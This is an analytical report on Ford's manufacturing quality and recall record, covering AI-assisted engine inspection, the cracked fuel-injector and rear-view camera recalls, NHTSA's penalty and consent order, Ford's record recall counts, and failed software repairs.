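Cameras cannot see inside a finished engine, so Ford takes engines apart. Its plants did this about once every three months until recently and now do it every day, according to Carscoops' *Ford Now Destroys One New Engine A Day*. Neil Wilson, who manages the Essex Engine Plant in Canada, said Ford copied the practice from its factory in Valencia, Spain, after finding that Valencia's engines had the best quality in the company.

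If a fault affects every engine, a daily teardown can reveal it within a day or so, while a quarterly one might take three months. Poon made this point in *I'm Ford's VP of Vehicle Hardware Engineering*, an interview with Ghacham (2026), saying that with three months between tests "a lot of engines go by". When a teardown finds a problem, Ford deals with it before releasing the shipment.

Random teardowns are much worse at finding rare faults. If one engine in 100 has a defect, workers would need about 100 random teardowns, on average, to find it. That would take 100 working days at one teardown a day, or 25 years at one a quarter.

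Ford uses AI to improve these odds. Software checks measurements taken as the engine moves down the line for unusual values, marks suspect engines with yellow or red flags, and shows the teardown workers which part to examine. Poon described similar software for the engine tests, which produce hundreds of complicated traces a day, too many for a person to compare closely.

Unlike MAIVS, this kind of AI learns what a normal measurement looks like and flags departures from it. Engineers don't need examples of past failures to train it, and it can detect a fault that nobody has seen before. An unusual measurement may also be harmless, and taking the engine apart is a good way to find out. This physical inspection checks the software's results, and Ford has not described doing the same for the cameras.

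One teardown found a wrongly fitted circlip, a small retaining ring, in a piston. Ford limited the problem to a few hundred vehicles, according to Guessing Headlights' *Ford Is Tearing Down Engines Every Day*. If that account is right, it shows how frequent checks can shorten the time a plant keeps making bad engines, even if they don't prevent the first one.

Ford also says its warranty measures have improved since the change, Carscoops reported. Ford calculates them by projecting a vehicle's lifetime repairs from its first three months or less on the road. Such early data can reveal assembly mistakes that show up quickly, but it is weak evidence about wear, especially since Ford now wants its engines and transmissions to last at least 15 years or 225,000 miles.

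### Which recalled vehicles the cameras could have checked

Ford has not published a full history of when it installed the cameras, but the reports give a rough one.

| Date | Reported use of the cameras | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Ford and IBM begin their partnership | WardsAuto |
| 2021 | Ford gives IBM an award for the inspection technology | WardsAuto |
| January 2024 | Van Dyke begins checking oil-pump seals | Bend Bulletin |
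| September 2024 | about 20 plants, more than 300 stations | Bend Bulletin |
| December 2024 | AiTriz in use | MENA TECH |
| 2025 | MAIVS in 27 plants, including Kentucky Truck | WardsAuto |
| June 2026 | 33 plants, more than 1,000 cameras | Rogelberg |

Walter LaPlante presented MAIVS at a trade show in 2022, according to the programme entry for *Mobile Artificial Intelligence Vision System* (LaPlante, 2022), so MENA TECH's start date of January 2024 is too late. January 2024 may be the date of the Van Dyke installation, which later reports mistook for the launch of the whole system.

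Ford built most of the vehicles in its recalls too early for MAIVS to have been involved. By Ford's count, vehicles from the 2021 model year or earlier made up more than 90 percent of its recall volume through May 2026. Ford built nearly all of them before the partnership with IBM began or in its first two years, when the system was new. Ford may have had other automated inspection equipment in those years.

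Whether MAIVS checked a particular part on a vehicle built from 2022 to 2024 depends on the plant and the part. Three hundred stations across 20 plants is an average of 15 per plant, and a vehicle has far more connections than 15 phones can photograph. Even in a plant that had MAIVS, most parts probably went unchecked by the system. The chance that a part was checked is higher for 2025 and 2026, but settling any particular case would still require a list of the parts checked at each plant.

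The cameras also can't detect every fault. Ford first tried MAIVS at its Chicago plant, which builds the Explorer and the Lincoln Aviator. In 2025 and 2026, that plant still built the vehicles with the reclining-seat fault, which a photograph would not have shown.

Ford's engine and transmission plants got the cameras later than its assembly plants did. Van Dyke was the first of these powertrain plants to use MAIVS. If the oil-pump station was the first at Van Dyke, no Ford engine or transmission built before January 2024 was checked with one of these phones in the plant that made it. An assembly plant could still have photographed the hoses and plugs on the outside of the engine once it was in the vehicle.

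## Cracked fuel injectors in the Bronco Sport and Escape

In July 2025 Ford recalled nearly 700,000 Bronco Sports and Escapes, two small SUVs, because a cracked fuel injector could start a fire under the hood. It was Ford's fourth recall over these injectors in less than three years. Dealers had carried out an earlier repair on about 470,000 of the vehicles.

The recalled Escapes and Bronco Sports all have the same 1.5-litre, three-cylinder turbocharged engine. Ford's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V467* (2025) lists 355,227 Escapes built from November 2018 to December 2022 and 339,044 Bronco Sports built from February 2020 to February 2024. Ford estimated that 0.3 percent of these vehicles, or about 2,100, had the defect.

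### How a crack becomes a fire

An injector is a valve that sprays fuel into an engine. Each of these engines has three high-pressure injectors, which work at about 250 bar, or 250 times atmospheric pressure.

The injector's supplier presses a metal part, the pole piece, into a slightly narrower opening in the valve body. Friction holds the two together, but the valve body stays stretched around the pole piece. Engineers call this an interference fit. Ford (2024) told NHTSA that excessive stress in this fit caused the cracks. The following year it learned that corrosion also contributed.

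Another component surrounds the valve body, so leaking fuel collects in a hollow in the cylinder head instead of spraying around the engine bay. It then runs out through a drain hole directly above the exhaust and turbocharger, where surfaces can reach 600°C, hot enough to ignite gasoline. Ford estimated that a cracked injector could leak up to 19 litres an hour.

### The reported fires

The earliest fire Ford knew of in these vehicles happened in September 2020, and its cause is unknown. Ford first suspected the oil separator rather than the fuel injectors. In 2022 it recalled vehicles with this engine because the separator could leak and cause a fire, but about ten vehicles then burned even though they had a newer separator or had passed the recall inspection.

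One of the burned Escapes had little damage and smelled of fuel. Ford removed the injectors from it and three other burned vehicles, and the supplier found one cracked injector from each. By November 2022 Ford (2022) had 54 reports of fires. Besides the four confirmed cracks, it judged that a leaking injector had probably caused 13 more of the fires and oil separators five. It could not determine the origin of 24.

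Ford's later fire totals vary widely because it counted different things. In October 2024 Ford gave NHTSA a list of 100 fires in which it could not rule out a cracked injector. The July 2025 recall report mentions only eight, all in vehicles where Ford had found a crack. The true number is probably in between, since Ford could no longer inspect many of the burned vehicles.

Ford's statements about injuries depend on the same distinction. In 2022 Ford reported four alleged injuries from two fires that the injectors might have caused. In July 2025 it told dealers that it knew of no injuries from fires related to cracked injectors.

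### Four recalls for one part

| Filed | US vehicles | Reason for the recall | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 521,746 | injectors could crack | software and a drain tube |
| March 2024 | 42,652 | a revised injector could also crack | the same |
| March 2025 | about 33,576 | the software was missing from vehicles recorded as repaired | software again |
| July 2025 | 694,271 | the earlier repair did not stop the cracking | new injectors, fuel rail and software |

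These four recalls add nearly 1.3 million vehicles to Ford's totals, but they involve fewer than 700,000 different vehicles. The last recall includes every vehicle in the first two, plus about 130,000 that Ford built with the suspect injectors and the leak-detection software already installed.

The second recall followed from Ford's decision, while it was dealing with the first, to leave the leak-detection software off new vehicles. According to Ford's *Certain 2022* (2024), a chronology of the second recall, the company did so because it trusted a revised injector that it began fitting on 17 October 2022. The new version had less stress in the fit. Data from the supplier, Vitesco, suggested that it was stronger, and results from vehicles in China supported this.

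Ford kept building vehicles without the software until January 2023, two months after it recalled half a million older ones to install it. At least five of the new vehicles caught fire. Ford tested injectors from two of them and found leaks.

### Detecting the leak without replacing the part

In the first two recalls, dealers installed software to detect leaks rather than replacing the injectors. The software monitors the fuel pressure, which should hold steady when the injectors are closed, so a drop means that fuel is escaping. According to Ford, the software responds to one loss of 0.4 grams or three losses of 0.2 grams. It detects a larger leak when the pump is working at nearly full capacity but the pressure is less than half of what it should be.

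The software then turns on a warning light and shuts off the high-pressure pump, which cuts the fuel pressure from 250 bar to 6 bar. It also reduces engine power, which keeps the exhaust cooler and limits the vehicle to about 40 mph. In Ford's two vehicle tests, the software took 23 and 27 seconds to detect the leak. The drain tube carries any leaked fuel past the hot surfaces and onto the road.

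Ford had considered replacing the injectors, but it would have needed 2.1 million of them and expected designing and making them to take too long, while software could reach owners quickly. Under the first recall, Ford also promised to replace any injector that leaked within 15 years or 150,000 miles. It again announced extended coverage for cracked injectors with the second recall in April 2024, according to Fortune (2024), but in June it told NHTSA that it had no plan for a similar programme for the vehicles in that recall.

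Michael Brooks, who runs the nonprofit Center for Auto Safety, called this a "Band-aid type recall" and accused Ford of avoiding the cost of new injectors. He considered Ford's estimated failure rate of 1 percent for these recalls to be high. He warned that a driver whose car suddenly slowed on a freeway could be hit while trying to get off it, according to the Associated Press' *Ford recalls nearly 43,000 SUVs due to gas leaks* (2024).

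NHTSA began investigating the repair in April 2024. In *Information Request ID RQ24-008* (2024), it told Ford that the repair did not address the root cause and left defective injectors in place until they failed. The agency was also concerned that the repair could create new dangers by letting fuel spill near the spark plugs and onto public roads.

Ford estimated that each vehicle with a cracked injector would spill 2.2 litres of fuel. It assumed a leak of 4.78 litres an hour and a speed of 30 mph over 14 miles, the distance its data showed owners typically drove between the warning and the repair. NHTSA asked whether any earlier recall had used a repair known to let fuel leak onto the road. Ford had found none, and compared the tube to the drain holes that carry away fuel when a driver overfills the tank.

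Ford's best evidence that the repair worked was a drop in fires. Among the vehicles in the first recall, it counted 81 possible injector fires before the repair and 11 after it, in 440,293 repaired vehicles, which cut the rate to about one-sixth. The two groups spent different amounts of time on the road, and Ford could not examine most of the burned vehicles, but such a large difference suggests that the software prevented fires.

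The software update may not have prevented all of the fires. In June 2024 two customers were test-driving a repaired Escape from a dealer's used stock when they smelled gas. They returned to the dealership, saw smoke from the dashboard and got out before flames appeared under the hood. Ford bought the vehicle and found a cracked injector, but the fire damage made it impossible to prove that the crack had caused the fire. Two of the eight burned vehicles in the 2025 recall report had the updated software.

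The software could not prevent the injectors from cracking. By June 2024 Ford knew of 1,154 possible injector leaks among about 600,000 vehicles that had the software, or one in 520. NHTSA's main objection therefore remained valid even if Ford was right about the fires.

### What Ford changed in 2025

During NHTSA's investigation, Ford tested injectors that dealers had replaced under warranty. In April and May 2025 it learned more about the role of corrosion. NHTSA set out its concerns in a technical briefing on 29 May, and the two sides met again on 10 June to discuss the fires and the fuel leaking onto the road. Ford agreed that month to replace every high-pressure injector in the recalled vehicles. NHTSA's closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), credits the investigation with prompting Ford to study the defect in more depth.

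The replacement injectors have a new design, and dealers will also replace the fuel rail, the pipe that feeds them. Ford told owners that the earlier repairs did not prevent cracks or leaks. It did not tell them to stop driving or to park outside.

The new parts were not ready when Ford announced the recall, so dealers could only install the old leak-detection software in vehicles that lacked it. In February 2026 NHTSA (2026) still listed the remedy as unavailable. Ford planned to begin sending owners letters about the final repair on 27 July 2026, more than three and a half years after the first injector recall.

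Ford had good reason to offer software in 2022 because it was fast, but it could have developed a better injector at the same time and replaced the old ones later. Had it started earlier, it might still have produced another flawed part, because it did not yet understand the corrosion. Ford stopped fitting the revised injector in new Bronco Sports in February 2024, well over a year before it agreed to replace those already on the road.

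### The $570 million charge

Ford estimated in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the July 2025 recall would cost about $570 million. That figure also covers the Kuga, a similar SUV that Ford sells abroad, and comes to about $660 for each of the 858,000 vehicles Ford was recalling worldwide.

Ford made the estimate while it was still choosing a repair, so the final cost may differ. It recorded the expense as a special item in its second-quarter 2025 results because of its size. The charge therefore reduced net income but not adjusted operating profit, which Ford gives investors as a measure of its regular business. Ford also excluded the charge from adjusted earnings per share and adjusted free cash flow, according to Fox Business' *Ford issues recall for more than 694,000 Bronco Sport, Escape vehicles*.

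### Where Ford could have caught the fault

An assembly-line camera would not normally have caught this defect. The injectors sit inside the cylinder head, and Ford told NHTSA that it could not see a crack without removing them. The cracks also develop with use, so removing and inspecting new injectors would normally have found no cracks. Ford has not said that an AI system inspected these injectors, and production began in 2018, before Ford's partnership with IBM on inspection cameras.

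Routine checks by the supplier would probably have missed the fault too. Ford's *Parts Change Log* (2024) shows that engineers tried to reduce the stress by changing the injector's specified dimensions. They cut one diameter from 10.65 to 10.64 and later to 10.63, and another from 10.78 to 10.75. The log gives no unit, but these are presumably millimetres. An injector could therefore match the original drawing exactly and still crack, so measuring it would not have revealed the problem. The supplier would have needed a long endurance test that combined fuel pressure, heat and corrosion.

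The first of those changes came before October 2022, and its stated purpose was to reduce stress in the fit. Engineers at Ford or the supplier therefore knew about the stress before the first injector recall, although they may not have known that it could lead to fires.

A design review had a better chance of preventing the fires. Even an engineer who expected the injectors to last could have asked where fuel would go if one leaked, which is the kind of question Ford now wants its veteran engineers to ask. The engine drawings would have shown a drain hole above the turbocharger. Moving the hole or shielding the hot surfaces could have made the cracks much less dangerous, though it would not have stopped them.

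Ford had another chance in October 2022, when it introduced the revised injector. A cautious reviewer might have insisted on keeping the leak-detection software until the new part had been in ordinary use for several years. The software already existed, so keeping it in the new vehicles should have cost little. Ford made both decisions before it began hiring the veterans, so these recalls can't be used to judge their work.

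In December 2026 Ford issued another recall for the same engine, covering 704,152 Escapes and Bronco Sports, because part of the catalytic converter, which cleans the exhaust, can crack and let carbon monoxide into the cabin while the vehicle idles. Ford attributed the cracks to unexpected fatigue from heat and mechanical stress, estimated that 18 percent of the vehicles could develop them, and knew of two deaths that may be connected, according to Anderson (2026), in *Ford, In Yet Another Recall, Bringing Back 704,000 Vehicles*.

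Ford's safety reviewers first saw a report of exhaust fumes in the cabin in January 2023. They traced it to a cracked converter and had as many as 169 related warranty claims, but closed the case a month later because they did not consider the risk unreasonable. Ford has now recalled the oil separators, injectors and converters on the same engine because they could leak. That points to weak durability testing before the engine went on sale. Even with better testing, though, Ford's reviewers would still have needed to interpret the converter's warranty claims correctly.

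## Rear-view cameras, the federal penalty and the record recall count

In February 2020 Ford began watching another set of warranty claims, for rear-view cameras that cut out or did not work. It recalled the vehicles that September. NHTSA decided that Ford had been too slow, and in November 2024 Ford accepted a $165 million civil penalty and a consent order that put its handling of recalls under outside supervision. The following year Ford recalled about three million older vehicles over their cameras and issued more recalls than any carmaker had ever issued in a year.

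### Bent terminals inside the camera

The United States made rear-view cameras mandatory in 2018, according to Carscoops' *Backup Cameras Have Triggered 21 Million Recalls* (2026). A blank screen in reverse can therefore breach a federal safety standard and lead to a recall.

Ford's first recall covered 620,246 vehicles from the 2020 model year, about a third of them F-150 pickups. Ford built them between October 2019 and June 2020 with cameras from Magna Electronics, a supplier in Michigan. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 20V-575* (2020), Ford traced the fault to a connector on the circuit board inside the camera. Pushing the pins into the connector bent its terminals too far for them to spring back, so they no longer gripped the pins firmly and the picture could come and go. Ford estimated that 47 percent of the vehicles had the defect.

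Ford's plants already checked every vehicle for a rear-view image, but some cameras failed in unsold vehicles on dealers' lots. Ford also tested nine vehicles against the federal standard during its investigation, and all nine passed. If 47 percent of the cameras were bad and a bad camera always failed the test, the chance of nine passes would have been about 1 in 300. Failure rates differed between models, so Ford may have tested some of the more reliable ones. But the result also suggests that many faulty cameras worked most of the time, in which case a brief check at the end of the line would have missed them.

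### Seven months from the first claims to a recall

Ford monitored the warranty claims from February to April 2020 and looked at what its supplier had changed the previous autumn. On 12 May the problem went to Ford's Critical Concern Review Group, which investigates possible safety defects.

NHTSA's research centre separately reported a trend of camera failures in new Escapes on 7 July, according to the agency's *Rearview Camera FMVSS 111 Noncompliance* (2021). The agency sent Ford five owners' complaints the next day. It met the company on 15 July and again on 24 August, when Ford presented data showing high failure rates in certain models. Ford approved a recall on 16 September and reported it on 23 September.

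The report arrived five working days after the approval, so Ford met the legal deadline if it ran from that decision. But under that reading, a company could delay the deadline indefinitely by delaying its formal decision. In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Ford had acted in time, recalled all the right vehicles and followed the reporting rules.

Ford had missed some vehicles. In April 2022 it added 21,904 pickups built in late 2019, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-252* (2022). In March 2024 it added 1,988 Explorers. Ford had said it last built Explorers with the bad cameras on 18 May 2020, but its plant records showed 27 May. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-188* (2024) attributes the discovery to talks between Ford and the agency about the investigation.

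The added vehicles came to less than 4 percent of the original recall. But Ford estimated that almost half of them had the defect, and the Explorer owners waited nearly three and a half years longer than everyone else for a recall.

NHTSA concluded that Ford had recalled the vehicles too late and had not provided accurate and complete recall information. Its announcement of the penalty did not give a date by which Ford should have acted. In its 2024 report, Ford still knew of no accidents or injuries related to the bent terminals, so the penalty was for how it handled the recall rather than for any known harm.

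Most owners eventually got a new camera. By autumn 2025 dealers had repaired 509,793 of the original 620,246 vehicles, or 82 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 20V575* (2025). That is well above the agency's average of 65.8 percent.

### The consent order

The penalty was the second largest in NHTSA's history, after the one for Takata, whose airbag inflators could explode. NHTSA divided the $165 million into three parts:

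- $65 million that Ford had to pay at once
- $55 million that the agency deferred
- $45 million for "performance obligations", which Ford spends on its own safety systems

NHTSA deferred the $55 million until it determines whether Ford has met its obligations, according to TTNews' *Ford Hit With $165 Million Penalty on Recall Failure*. Ford may therefore pay the government only $65 million if it complies.

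The order also required Ford to review every recall it had issued in the previous three years, check that each covered the right vehicles and file new recalls where necessary. An independent third party oversees this work, recommends changes and assesses whether Ford is complying with the order and with federal law. Ford and NHTSA meet every quarter. The order lasts three years, until November 2027, and NHTSA can extend all or part of it for a fourth year.

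Some of the required investments would have helped in this case. Ford has to build a system to record the components in each vehicle, which should prevent mistakes like the wrong end date for the Explorers. It must also open a laboratory for imaging low-voltage electronics, where engineers could see a bent terminal without taking the camera apart. The laboratory could help Ford explain failures sooner, but NHTSA does not indicate that it will screen vehicles on the assembly line.

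Ford must also improve its analysis of safety data, get its departments to share information and decide on recalls faster. These changes could raise recall totals even if the vehicles stay the same.

### Three million more vehicles in 2025

In February 2025 Ford re-examined the scope of a 2022 camera recall, as paragraph 44 of the order required. That review led Ford to recall about 160,000 vehicles from the 2015 model year in April, according to Insurance Journal's *Ford Recalls 1.9 Million Vehicles Over Faulty Rear-View Camera* (2025).

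Two much larger camera recalls followed that autumn. The headline figure of 1.9 million vehicles is worldwide and includes 1.46 million in the United States.

| | September 2020 | September 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicles | 620,246 | 1,456,417 | 1,448,655 |
| Build dates | October 2019 to June 2020 | June 2014 to December 2018 | February 2014 to December 2020 |
| Share with the defect (Ford's estimate) | 47% | 2.7% | 1% |
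| Faulty vehicles implied | about 292,000 | about 39,000 | about 14,000 |
| Accidents Ford knew of | none | 18 | 5 |

A different connector fault caused the September 2025 recall. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V572* (2025), one of Magna's suppliers changed the connector's tooling without authorisation, and the terminals then pressed too lightly on the pins. A loose contact lets the metal surfaces rub together, and corrosion builds up until the picture fails. A connector change in December 2018 ended the problem, but within a year another change at the supplier introduced the terminals that bent.

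Ford did not find a specific cause for the October recall. It examined cameras from vehicles in use and from salvage yards, but could not identify a safety defect common to all the vehicles with that type of camera. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V695* (2025), Ford and the agency agreed on a level of owner complaints, and Ford recalled the model years above it. It put the rest into a "customer satisfaction program", which is not a recall. Ford planned to tell owners about the final repair only in June and July 2026, more than eight months after announcing the recall.

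NHTSA drew Ford's attention to both problems. In December 2024, less than three weeks after announcing the penalty, it sent Ford seven complaints about cameras in the Lincoln MKC, a small SUV. Ford's reviewers compared them with warranty records and found no trend. By August 2025, after a wider investigation, Ford had counted 44,123 warranty claims worldwide for the problem, the first from May 2014. NHTSA had raised the problem behind the October recall in January 2025, when it pointed out complaint trends on nine models.

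Ford's estimates of the share of faulty cameras are probably too low, because they are close to the rates of warranty claims, and many cameras that corroded after the basic warranty ended would not have produced a claim. For the September recall, Ford estimated 2.7 percent and reported 27 claims per 1,000 vehicles, which is the same rate. For the October recall, it estimated 1 percent and reported 8 claims per 1,000.

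Ford issued at least five other camera recalls in 2025. The largest, in May, covered about 1.08 million vehicles, and the smallest covered 4,721, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V161* (2026). Together with the April, September and October recalls, they covered about 4.4 million vehicles, roughly a third of Ford's total for the year, though some vehicles may be counted more than once.

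Repairs went slowly in some of these recalls. By the end of 2025, dealers had repaired 173 of the 12,219 vehicles in a recall from that spring, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V312* (2026). By March 2026, they had repaired about a quarter of the 91,580 vehicles in another recall, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V048* (2026).

Camera recalls continued in 2026. Two in March covered 1.7 million vehicles, one because the picture could appear reversed and the other because a part could overheat and blank the screen. In August Ford recalled tens of thousands of F-150 and F-250 pickups over a software fault (Viviani, 2026, *Ford F-150, F-250 recall issued over rear camera issue*). In September it recalled more than 11,000 Rangers from the 2026 model year because the screen could lose power (Mion, 2026, *Ford issues recall for 11,000 pickups over blank screen, rearview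 camera risk*). The cause may be a counterfeit component, and nearly half of the trucks may have the problem (Viviani, 2026, *Over 11,000 Ford pickups recalled due to a possibly counterfeit component*).

A driver sees much the same blank screen whether the fault is in the camera, the wiring, the software or the display, so the long run of "camera recalls" does not mean that Ford repeatedly failed to fix one part. For example, Ford built every vehicle in the September 2025 recall before it began fitting the cameras covered by the 2020 recall.

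### Where a check could have found the bad connectors

Both connector faults arose at suppliers. Ford's check on the assembly line could detect a camera that was already dead, but not one that failed a week later on a dealer's lot or corroded over several years.

Ford's AI inspection phones would probably not have helped, because they could have photographed the plug on the outside of the camera but not the terminals inside. Ford has not disclosed whether a person or a machine checked the image in 2019 and 2020. Ford built these vehicles before the phones were in wide use, so the camera recalls are poor evidence about the phones.

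A longer test, such as shaking the camera while watching for the picture to flicker, might have caught some of the bent terminals. Testing the connector before it went into a camera would have been better still. In both cases the terminals held the pins too weakly, so measuring their grip on a sample from each batch could have revealed the faults, in some vehicles years before the first blank screen.

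An engineer experienced with connectors would probably ask for such a measurement whenever a supplier proposed a new design, so the 2019 change was a good candidate for a design review. But nobody had asked permission for the tooling change, so there was nothing to review. To find it, Ford or Magna would have had to test incoming parts or inspect the smaller supplier's factory.

The recall reports do not give the cost of the repairs. The $165 million penalty does not include the cost of replacement cameras and dealers' labour, some of which Ford may recover from Magna. Magna also recalled 250,292 cameras from Ford and Chrysler vehicles, according to NHTSA.

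### The record totals

Ford issued 153 recalls in 2025, covering about 12.9 million vehicles. Some reports, including one from Fox Business on 26 December, give 152. The previous record was 77, which General Motors set in 2014. Ford had already passed 103 recalls with a third of the year left, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Ford recalls 1.4M vehicles over rearview camera issue*.

Ford accounted for about 17 percent of all US vehicle recalls that year and 44 percent of the vehicles recalled, far more than its market share.

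Galhotra put the number of vehicles recalled in 2026 at about 12 million, below Carscoops' July count of 13.5 million, perhaps because he used an earlier cut-off date. The newest total is from Kalmowitz (2026), who reported on 7 December in *Ford's Major Quality Control Issues Were Linked To 2 Recent Deaths* that Ford had issued 249 recalls covering 28,028,949 vehicles in "just the past two years".

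If that means 2025 and 2026, subtracting the 2025 figures leaves 96 recalls and about 15.1 million vehicles for 2026. This fits Daily Voice's count from 9 November plus the December recall for cracked catalytic converters.

| Ford's US recalls | Recalls | Vehicles | Vehicles per recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 153 | 12.9 million | 84,000 |
| 2026, to 28 July | 61 | 13.5 million | 221,000 |
| 2026, to 9 November | 85 | 14.2 million | 167,000 |
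| 2026, to 7 December (by subtraction) | 96 | 15.1 million | 157,000 |

The trailer-module recall makes up 29 percent of the 2026 total and is one of the five largest in Ford's history, according to *These Are Ford's 5 Largest Recalls In History* (Mikulic, 2026). Adding the two camera recalls from March brings the share to about 40 percent.

### Is Ford searching harder or building worse vehicles?

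Ford attributes the surge to now looking harder for defects and correcting old recalls. The October 2025 camera recall supports this well. Ford recalled 1.45 million vehicles, some of them 11 years old, without finding a common safety defect and with an estimated failure rate of 1 percent. Its two big camera recalls that autumn covered almost five times as many vehicles as the 2020 recall but, by Ford's own estimates, less than a fifth as many faulty cameras. Even if those estimates are low, Ford was willing to recall vehicles for a much smaller risk than before.

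Carscoops, citing a Bloomberg analysis, reported that all manufacturers together recalled 5.84 million vehicles over cameras in 2025. Ford's share would be about three-quarters if that total and the count for Ford cover the same recalls. That may be because Ford's cameras are worse than its rivals', but Ford was also under a consent order about cameras, and a rival with the same failure rate might not have issued a recall.

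Ford deserves less credit for searching for defects, because NHTSA required or prompted some of the stricter searching that Ford describes. NHTSA raised the problem in both of the big camera recalls, and in one of them Ford's reviewers at first saw no trend in the complaints.

Repeat recalls explain only part of the record number. Accardi linked about 40 recalls, roughly a quarter of the 2025 total, to faulty software fixes. Without them, Ford would still have issued about 113, nearly 50% more than General Motors' old record. The repeats also reflect a real failure, because Ford had told owners that dealers had fixed their vehicles.

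The age of the vehicles helps Ford's case, but its claim that more than 90 percent of recall volume comes from the 2021 model year and earlier is hard to reconcile with the trailer-module recall. If Ford built the 4.37 million trucks in that recall at a steady rate from January 2020 to February 2026, about two-thirds of them, or nearly three million, date from 2022 or later. Ten percent of Ford's recall volume would be only 1.35 million vehicles, even using the higher total from the end of July. The claim is consistent with this estimate only if Ford dates recalled vehicles by their original design rather than by when it built them.

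The age of the vehicles in the older camera recalls shows that the poor quality is not new and that Ford took up to a decade to deal with it.

If Ford's review of old recalls caused much of the surge, as the company says, the number of recalls should fall once the review is finished. The drop from 153 to about 96 fits that explanation. The rise in vehicles recalled does not contradict it, because the trailer module accounts for so many of them. The module problem is a separate defect, though, not a correction of an old recall.

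The evidence from 2025 therefore mostly concerns vehicles that Ford built years earlier and its past reluctance to recall them. It shows little about whether Ford's newest vehicles are better. Finding out would require sorting the recalls by build year and comparing vehicles after the same time on the road.

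## Recalls for software faults and for repairs that failed

Ford's largest recall of 2026 came from a timing error in the software that runs the integrated trailer module, a small computer that connects a vehicle to its trailer. The simpler version controls the trailer's stop lamps and turn signals, and the "High series" version also controls the trailer's electric brakes. In the same year, Ford had to recall hundreds of thousands of older vehicles again because dealers might never have installed the software meant to repair them.

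### How the trailer module loses contact

A parked vehicle's computers go into a sleep mode, and the trailer module has to rejoin the vehicle's data network at the next start. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V104* (2026) attributes the fault to a race condition, an error in which the result depends on the order of two events. These are apparently the module's power-up and a change to the setting that holds its network connection in standby. If they happen in the wrong order, the module is switched on but cannot communicate.

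The trailer then loses everything the module controls, but the towing vehicle's lights still work. The driver sees a "Trailer brake module fault" message, and the turn-signal indicator flashes fast. A driver who understands the message can stop before reaching the road, but one who ignores it may tow a heavy trailer with no brakes or brake lights.

The recall covers 4,381,878 vehicles, slightly more than Ford later gave in its bulletin to dealers.

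| Vehicle | Model years | Number |
|---|---|---|
| F-150 | 2021–2026 | 2,298,573 |
| Super Duty (F-250 to F-600) | 2022–2026 | 1,135,265 |
| Maverick | 2022–2026 | 412,265 |
| Expedition | 2022–2027 | 317,682 |
| Ranger | 2024–2026 | 129,885 |
| Lincoln Navigator | 2022–2027 | 75,058 |
| E-Transit | 2026 | 13,150 |

The same module also went into accessory kits for the F-150, which needed a separate recall that summer, according to NHTSA (2026). Horizon Global, a supplier, makes the module in Mexico. Ford did not say in its filing whether Horizon or Ford wrote the faulty code.

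Ford estimated that 1 percent of the vehicles, or about 44,000, had the defect. Every vehicle needs the new software, so the estimate presumably counts only those in which the fault will occur. Ford knew of 405 warranty claims that might be related, about one for every 10,800 vehicles, and of no accidents. Many drivers may have seen the message when they had no trailer attached, or found it gone the next time they started the vehicle.

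### Ford first decided against a recall

Ford's safety reviewers began examining the fault on 21 October 2025. A federal standard forbids additional equipment that makes a vehicle's required lighting less effective, and the reviewers considered whether this applied to the module. They also noted that the fault arose at random while the vehicle was stationary, and that the warnings appeared before the drive began. They closed the case on 6 November.

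At a monthly meeting in December, NHTSA told Ford that losing the trailer's lamps could breach the standard, and stressed how critical those lamps are. Ford reopened the case on 20 January 2026 and asked for newer warranty data. The reviewers had known of 57 claims, and by 4 February they had 405. The count probably rose so fast mostly because the search was wider, which would mean that Ford had closed the case on incomplete figures. Ford approved the recall on 13 February.

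Ford kept building vehicles with the fault until that month. It averaged about 60,000 of them a month over the period the recall covers, so it may have built some 180,000 in the three months after the reviewers closed the case. A quicker decision would have prevented only some of these, because engineers still had to prepare the new software.

### Repairing four million vehicles with software

A dealer can reprogram the module in 18 minutes and needs no parts. Ford can also send the update wirelessly, and it let owners who don't tow wait for that. Updating every vehicle at a dealer would take about 1.3 million hours of work, so the wireless option should save Ford a great deal of money. Ford has not published the cost of this recall.

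The software was ready for most models on 18 March. Ford scheduled it to be ready for the 2021 F-150 on 30 March, and for the 2022 Super Duty and the 2022 to 2024 Maverick on 29 May. In its announcement, Ford (2026) expected to finish sending over-the-air updates to all the vehicles by May.

Software recalls can move quickly because nobody has to wait for parts. In 2025 Ford recalled 24,655 vehicles over a software error that could cut drive power. It counted 9,661 as repaired within four weeks of the first letters to owners and 19,312, or 78 percent, by the end of March 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V239* (2026). But a count of completed repairs is only as reliable as the evidence that the software was installed, and for years Ford's evidence was poor.

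### How a failed repair became a completed one

A technician installs an update by connecting a Ford service tool to the vehicle and sending the software to the right module. The current tool, FDRS, replaced an older one called IDS. After the update, the dealer claims payment from Ford with a labour code, which also closes the recall for that vehicle.

The tool sometimes wrongly reported success, so dealers returned some vehicles to their owners believing the repair had worked, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Dubious Record* (2025). Ford also said in March 2025 that vehicles that had missed earlier updates may need several downloads to reach the current version, so a technician could stop too soon.

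An owner would often have no way of noticing that a software repair had failed. In some Mustangs from 2020 to 2023, a software fault keeps the brake warning lamp from lighting when the brake fluid reservoir is empty. Ford had to repeat that recall because some cars recorded as repaired might not have received the update. Their drivers might discover this only after losing brake fluid without a warning.

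Ford's quality office exposed the problem in November 2024 by asking for an audit of a sample of software recalls. For the first three recalls, the auditors could not confirm from the tool's data that dealers had installed the right software. They then listed the software versions for each earlier campaign and compared them with the records of individual vehicles. According to Ford's *Chronology of Defect / Noncompliance Determination*, they concluded that 98.2 percent of repairs under one 2022 recall had worked.

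A failure rate of 1.8 percent is low, but Ford had to issue a new recall for each campaign with even a few failures, so it reissued about 40 software recalls in 2025. Most came early in the year, since Kelley Blue Book (2025) had counted 33 partial repeats among Ford's first 89 recalls by July. Some were small, such as one that covered 1,168 of the more than 70,000 vehicles in a 2024 recall over windows that could pinch fingers, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Repeat Window Recall for Ford Ranger, Lincoln Nautilus*.

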